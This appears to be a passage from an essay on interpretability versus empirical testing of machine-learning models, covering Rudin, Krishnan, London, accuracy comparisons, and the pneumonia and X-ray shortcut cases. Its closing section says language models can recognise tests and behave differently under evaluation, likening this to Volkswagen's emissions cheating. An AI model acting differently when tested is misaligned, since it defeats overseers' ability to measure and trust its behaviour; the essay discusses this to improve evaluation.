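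Critics worry that practical tests will displace research aimed at understanding models. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability researchers do the extra work of looking inside a model and are then judged against methods that skip it. As a result, the work that performs best on the task survives, even if it doesn't help anyone understand the model. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one researcher doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance how their theories would change the world, let alone promised results within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small practical steps.

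David Bau, who leads an interpretability laboratory, wrote the best-known defence of research without an immediate use. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) compares the field to glassmaking in Venice around 1600, when craftsmen made lenses for spectacles. Galileo used Venetian glass to build a telescope and won a higher salary by showing the city's senators distant ships. He then pointed it at the sky and saw the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers a similar opportunity, because researchers can take apart a second example of intelligence and study questions such as what it means to think.

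The story is persuasive partly because Galileo succeeded. Many other curious people built instruments and discovered nothing, and there is no record of how many. A reader also objected that Galileo had serious astronomical questions in mind, and Bau agreed and revised the essay. The Google DeepMind team recommends exploring freely for a limited period (it aims for two weeks) and then testing the resulting idea on a task, which leaves some room for this kind of work. But two weeks would be too short for many scientific questions.

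Nobody in this debate wants to stop basic research. Orgad and colleagues call exploratory work necessary, and Moshkovitz and colleagues criticize methods promoted as helping particular people, not studies meant to understand networks for their own sake. Bau's argument is a good reason to fund such studies, but not for a hospital to buy a heatmap tool. The seller should still have to show that the tool helps radiologists.

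### Krishnan's case against interpretability

The philosopher Maya Krishnan questions whether practitioners need interpretability. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), she argues that the word has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can say whether a technical method has achieved it. The confusion at Daimler Truck fits this argument. She also argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as avoiding discrimination or justifying a decision, and can often achieve that in other ways. In her view, people who treat opacity as the problem overlook solutions that leave the network opaque.

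Her argument works well for several of the people in the council's case. The regulator wants to know whether the network discriminates, and can compare outcomes for different groups. The validator wants to know how often it fails, and can test it on past requests. The widow wants the council to correct her record, and a right to see and amend her data would help her even if nobody could explain the ranking.

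Comparing outcomes is less useful to the developer. It would show her that people who live alone rank too low, but not that past phone calls are the cause. She could remove inputs one at a time and retrain the network until the gap closed, which is a reasonable alternative to an explanation when there are only twelve inputs. But a language model that processes whole case files may have no separate input to remove, and looking inside the model might be the quicker way to find the fault.

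Sometimes people also want the explanation itself. If the council refuses to send a carer, the widow may want to know why, even if the ranking was accurate and her record was correct. The law can give her a right to an answer, as it did for the woman refused a phone contract in Austria. Krishnan could reply that the council owes the widow a justification, such as "other applicants had greater medical needs", and that an official can give one without describing the network's calculations. This would be enough if the official had compared the applicants and decided herself, but if she had simply followed the network, the reason she gives may have played no part in the decision.

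## When can test results stand in for understanding?

Krishnan's argument works only if people can learn what they need to know about a network by testing it. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin doubts that they can when a decision affects someone's health or freedom, and she wants people to use interpretable models for such decisions. Her opponents reply that doctors have long used treatments that did well in tests before anyone understood how they worked. The two sides disagree about how accurate interpretable models are and about what a good test result proves.

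### Rudin's case against opaque models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a post-hoc explanation can never be completely faithful to the model it explains. If it matched everything the model computed, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a reader usually cannot tell whether it is wrong in a particular case.

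An explanation can match a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model works. Suppose a model predicts whether people will be arrested again from their age and criminal record. In the American data, both are correlated with race, so a second model could imitate the first quite well by using race. An explanation based on the second model would then attribute a prediction to the person being black, although the original model never used race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it built an imitation of COMPAS that included race and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race.

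Complicated models also give people more chances to make mistakes. COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If staff enter 1% of them wrongly, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). A program that Rudin helped develop found three short rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, that predicted arrests in one Florida county about as well as COMPAS. A judge can apply these rules in seconds and see that they don't include the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS doesn't include it either, but many judges may not know that.

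Rudin's case would be weaker if interpretable models were much less accurate. She calls it a myth that they must be, at least for structured data (tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or income). When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the accuracy of different methods varied by at most 1% on the same data. Her team gained more by reading its models to find and correct errors in the data.

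Rudin suggests that for some high-stakes decisions, the law could forbid a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would make anyone introducing a black box report how accurate interpretable methods are at the same task. Either rule would require someone to compare the two, which she says many researchers never attempt.

### How much accuracy do interpretable models give up?

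Researchers usually make this comparison with the AUC, which is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Tests of Epic's sepsis model also used the AUC.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, trained four kinds of opaque model, including a neural network, on 13 tabular datasets. On the eight with yes-or-no outcomes, the opaque models had an average AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an interpretable model that adds up values read from a curve for each input, and 0.883 for a simple weighted sum. Given 1,000 pairs of cases, each with one "yes" and one "no", the opaque models would rank 83 pairs in the wrong order and the interpretable model 100. That difference might matter a great deal to a cancer clinic but probably not to a shop deciding whom to send a catalogue.

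Selbæk and Hammer say their results are some evidence against Rudin's view. But their interpretable model could not represent interactions between inputs, such as heavy card use that is risky only for people with large debts. An explainable boosting machine can represent interactions between selected pairs of inputs. Like their model, it adds up curves, but it also includes a small table for each selected pair, which a person can still read. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) compares an explainable boosting machine with XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, on twelve datasets. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) compares one with nine other models at identifying which of 442,067 respondents to an American health survey had had a heart attack, based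 on their answers.

| Comparison | AUC of interpretable model | AUC of opaque model |
|---|---|---|
| Selbæk and Hammer, eight tables | 0.900 | 0.917 (average of four kinds) |
| *Learning Auditable Classifier Models*, twelve tables | 0.853 | 0.838 (XGBoost) |
| Bin Tareaf and colleagues, one survey | 0.843 | 0.844 (best of those tested) |

Neural networks often have no advantage on tabular data, even over other opaque models. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), two methods based on decision trees predicted credit risk better than every neural network the researchers trained. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) reports a similar result for freight data, where a tree-based model was right 86.8% of the time and the linear and neural models were right between 83.3% and 85.0% of the time. A lender that uses a neural network on thirty columns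 of numbers should therefore be able to show what it gained.

Rudin is right that interpretable models do not have to be less accurate on tabular data, but they sometimes are. Buyers cannot know in advance, so they have to compare both kinds of model on their own data. They should also check that they can follow the interpretable model. One of Selbæk and Hammer's datasets, for detecting spam, has 57 columns, and few people could keep 57 curves, one for each column, in mind.

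Selbæk and Hammer suggest that a buyer can keep the accurate opaque model and explain it afterwards. A predictor they built only from SHAP explanations had an AUC of 0.895, nearly as good as the interpretable model's. But the same explanations reproduced only about 80% of the variation in the opaque models' own predictions. Much of the rest came from interactions between inputs, which Selbæk and Hammer believe gave the opaque models their advantage, so the explanations tend to leave out the reason the buyer chose an opaque model.

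### Images and language

The results for tables are weak evidence about images, because a column such as age means something to a person before anyone trains a model, while a single pixel means almost nothing. A network that processes scans has to build intermediate features from millions of pixels, and people may have no words for those features.

Rudin accepts that deep networks do far better than other methods on images, but thinks designers can make them partly interpretable without losing accuracy. One such design compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures and shows the user the closest matches. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) mentions several studies in which designs of this general kind were about as accurate as ordinary networks. A radiologist could look at the matching scans and judge whether they were relevant.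 But an opaque network would still have determined what counts as similar, so she could see that two patches matched, but not whether they matched because of the edge of a tumour or the brightness of the film.

Rudin's proposed ban applies only where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. It would not affect language models, because nobody knows how to build an interpretable one that can do the same work. People who want to keep language models out of high-stakes work need a different argument, such as that nobody can test them well enough.

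### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine does not meet the standard that critics set for neural networks. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and why it works is still uncertain.

Treatments based on plausible explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons used to remove the whole breast and much of the surrounding tissue because they believed this made cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. Many people expected high doses of vitamins to prevent disease. But when researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, more of them developed cancer and died than in the comparison group. London called a blanket preference for simpler models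 "a lethal prejudice" and concluded that tested accuracy matters more than explanation when doctors know little about causes.

*The Allure of Simplicity* describes this as an argument from consistency, because it asks people to judge networks by the same evidence as other medical treatments. Few networks would do well by that standard, since a new drug normally has to go through randomised trials and few AI medical devices have. London himself wants hospitals to use a system only after trials against standard care, and only for tasks on which it has been tested. Drugs are also more stable. Aspirin is the same chemical in every hospital, but a network may receive different images when a hospital buys a new scanner.

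Hatherley and colleagues give the best reply to London, arguing that an accurate model does not necessarily help patients because doctors may ignore or misinterpret advice they do not understand. A less accurate model that doctors can follow might therefore do more good. This is possible, but the experiments on explanations give little reason to expect it, since people who could see how a model worked seldom made better decisions. Researchers can also find out whether a model helps by measuring what happens to patients, as the MASAI trial did with an opaque network, so the objection supports running trials more than it supports using simpler models.

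Test results cannot stand in for understanding when a patient is owed a reason. *"Just" accuracy?* argues that fair procedure demands explainability when AI helps to allocate scarce medical resources. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* discusses decisions to stop treatment that doctors think cannot work. Families often dispute these decisions because nobody has made clear whether treatment is being stopped because it would fail or because the hospital needs the bed for someone else. They still would not know which reason applied if the hospital could predict death more accurately.

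### Reliable processes and opaque people

*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) defends opaque medical AI using reliabilism, a theory of knowledge in which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gives true results, even if the believer cannot describe the process. For example, people trust their eyesight without knowing how the retina works.

Their example is an imaginary program that calculates doses of chemotherapy. A doctor can be justified in believing its answer if there is good evidence that the program is reliable. They describe four kinds of evidence:

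- developers have compared its results with known solutions and with experiments
- the results do not depend on some arbitrary feature of the model
- similar methods have a record of success
- experts have assessed it

They also point out that the program used to explain a network may itself be opaque, in which case the doctor is still relying on a black box.

A high test score is not enough on this view. *Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) discusses a network that two researchers trained in 2016 to separate about 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". Its AUC was 0.954. When the researchers retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that the original network had found a real pattern. Durán replies that no score could justify believing that someone is a criminal because of the shape of their mouth. The biologist Carl Bergstrom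 and the information scientist Jevin West later argued that the network had probably only learned to recognise smiles, which were more common in the non-criminals' photographs because these came from the web and not from the police.

A harder problem for reliabilism is to say which cases a process must be reliable for. Suppose the chemotherapy program is right for 99% of adults but wrong for most adults with one kidney. A patient with one kidney belongs to both groups, so whether the program counts as reliable for him depends on how the doctor describes him. Philosophers call this the generality problem. A doctor who knew how the program worked might notice that it ignored kidney function. If she does not know, she depends on the testers having checked such patients separately.

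Durán and Jongsma accept that a justified belief does not settle what a doctor should do. If a reliable program warns that a premature baby may develop sepsis, one doctor may give antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of their argument compelling but emphasise the difference between believing a result and being entitled to act on it.

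John Zerilli and colleagues ask whether critics hold machines to a higher standard than people. Nobody can inspect a doctor's brain, and people are often wrong about their own motives and make up reasons afterwards. On this view, a doctor's account of her diagnosis is also a post-hoc explanation, and nobody knows whether it matches her actual reasoning. European law does have a double standard, since the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation only when a machine made the decision.

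One difference is that people can question a doctor, as *AI in Cardiac Imaging* notes. Her answers are useful because they give colleagues something to check, even if she is wrong about what first made her suspicious. If she mentions a shadow behind the heart, for example, a colleague can look for it. A chatbot can answer questions too, so the difference may shrink if its answers point to facts that people can verify.

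A network's mistakes also affect more people. A doctor's blind spot affects her own patients, and a colleague who trained elsewhere may notice it. If hundreds of hospitals install the same network, they all have the same blind spot. This is a good reason to test a network more thoroughly than a single doctor, but it does not show that the network must be explainable.

### The pneumonia model that misjudged asthma

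In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate. Another model, trained on the same data, produced rules people could read, including one that asthma lowered a patient's risk.

Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so the hospitals in the study usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The extra treatment there made them less likely to die than other patients. The researchers assumed that the neural network had therefore learned to predict a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. Since they could not tell what else it had learned, they decided not to use it on patients and chose a less accurate model that they could read.

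Rich Caruana, who had trained the neural network, returned to the problem with colleagues in 2015. They built an interpretable model about as accurate as the best opaque ones they tried. It also associated asthma with a lower risk, but this time the doctors could see that part of the model and remove it.

Standard testing would not have caught the fault. The asthma rule would have improved the network's score on more patients from the same hospitals, or from another hospital with the same intensive care policy, because patients with asthma did die less often there. As London points out, the prediction was correct for patients who received the usual care. It would be dangerous only if a hospital used it to decide who should receive that care.

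A trial in which hospitals sent home the patients the network rated low-risk would have exposed the problem, but some people with asthma might have died first. It would have been safer to list the network's average prediction for patients with each recorded condition and show the list to a doctor, who would probably have noticed asthma at once. The researchers could have done this without looking inside the network, but they would have needed a reason to make the list, and a good accuracy score isn't one. A readable model doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice the fault either. In the apartment experiments, people who could see the model's weights still missed a badly overpriced bathroom.

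### The X-ray networks that recognised hospitals

John Zech and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. One was trained on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health in Maryland. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but 0.815 on images from Indiana University's hospitals.

About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the NIH. A program could therefore do well by recognising the hospital and giving every Mount Sinai image a higher score. The researchers calculated that this alone would reach an AUC of 0.861. Their networks could tell the hospitals apart almost perfectly, and heatmaps showed them using the markers that staff place at the edges of X-rays. Rudin describes a network that picked up on the word "portable", which identified the type of machine.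 Hospitals often use portable machines for patients who are too ill to go to the X-ray department.

Rudin writes that nobody could have missed this problem with an interpretable model, or even with explanations of an opaque one. But a better test also revealed it. The drop in Indiana showed that something was wrong, and the heatmaps helped the researchers identify the cause.

A test at another hospital would have been less useful if that hospital also used portable machines for its sickest patients and labelled the images in the same way, because the same shortcut would have worked there. The network would have scored well, then failed when the hospital started using portable machines for everyone. Someone who already suspected that the network was relying on the label could cover it up and see whether the scores changed. That test is easy to run and doesn't require access to the network's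 weights, but as with asthma, the tester first has to think of it.

### Four conditions for relying on tests

These cases can be put in more general terms. Suppose a network reads number plates for a car park and gets 2% wrong in daylight and 20% wrong at night. Its overall error rate is

(share of daytime cases × 2%) + (share of night cases × 20%).

A network that gets 2% of daytime photographs of cars wrong and 20% of night ones will have a measured error rate of 1.9% + 1%, or 2.9%, if 5% of the test photographs were taken at night. If half the cars arrive at night when the same network is in use, its error rate will be 1% + 10%, or 11%, almost four times the test result. The same calculation works for any number of types of case, and a tester can misjudge either how common each type is or how often the network gets it wrong.

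To get the shares right, she needs test data that include every kind of case that matters, in roughly the right proportions, with the same information that will be available in use. The heart attack survey did not meet the last requirement. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already diagnosed heart disease and whether the person had had a chest scan, both of which often follow a heart attack. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues removed these two inputs, the AUC of every model fell by about 0.05, so the interpretable model's score had been as inflated as the others. The researchers found the problem by asking what a screening programme would know about a person, which required only the list of inputs.

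The tester must also observe the outcomes to get the error rates right. A parking company can check a plate reading against the photograph. Lenders don't see whether the applicants they reject would have repaid, but some could find out by approving a small random sample of the people their model would turn down. They would lose money on some of these loans, but they would learn how often the model wrongly rejects applicants. A court could hardly justify releasing a random sample of dangerous prisoners to measure a model's error rate.

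Conditions must also stay stable after the test. Bin Tareaf and colleagues applied their models, unchanged, to 430,755 people who answered the survey a year later, and the AUCs differed by at most 0.002. Conditions are less stable for a bank's fraud model, because criminals adapt to it. Using a model can also change the conditions itself. The asthma patients were low-risk only as long as doctors kept treating them as high-risk. Regular monitoring can reveal such changes, but relying on it is reasonable only if the early failures are not too harmful.

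Finally, the system must not behave differently when it is being tested, or its error rate in the test will differ from its error rate in use. This can happen even without a neural network. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software recognised an official emissions test and turned on the full pollution controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Language models create the same problem when they recognise tests, which they can do without being programmed to.

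If all four conditions hold, a company that runs enough tests can estimate an opaque network's error rate as accurately as an interpretable one's. Measuring very rare failures can take more tests than anyone could run, as it does for airliners. The company still has to decide whether the error rate is acceptable.

Understanding how a system works can sometimes help people predict its behavior in conditions that the test data leave out. An engineer who knew that the plate reader depended on strong contrast could predict, without any night photographs, that it would struggle at night. She might be wrong, as the surgeons were about breast cancer, so she should test it on some night photographs if she can.

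More tests of the same kind will not help if the system can recognise them, because it can pass them all. Researchers discovered Volkswagen's emissions cheating by putting measuring equipment in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads, where the software did not detect a test. A developer can similarly check a language model in real use, but only for common situations. For rare and dangerous ones, the developer has to make the test indistinguishable from real use or find evidence inside the model.
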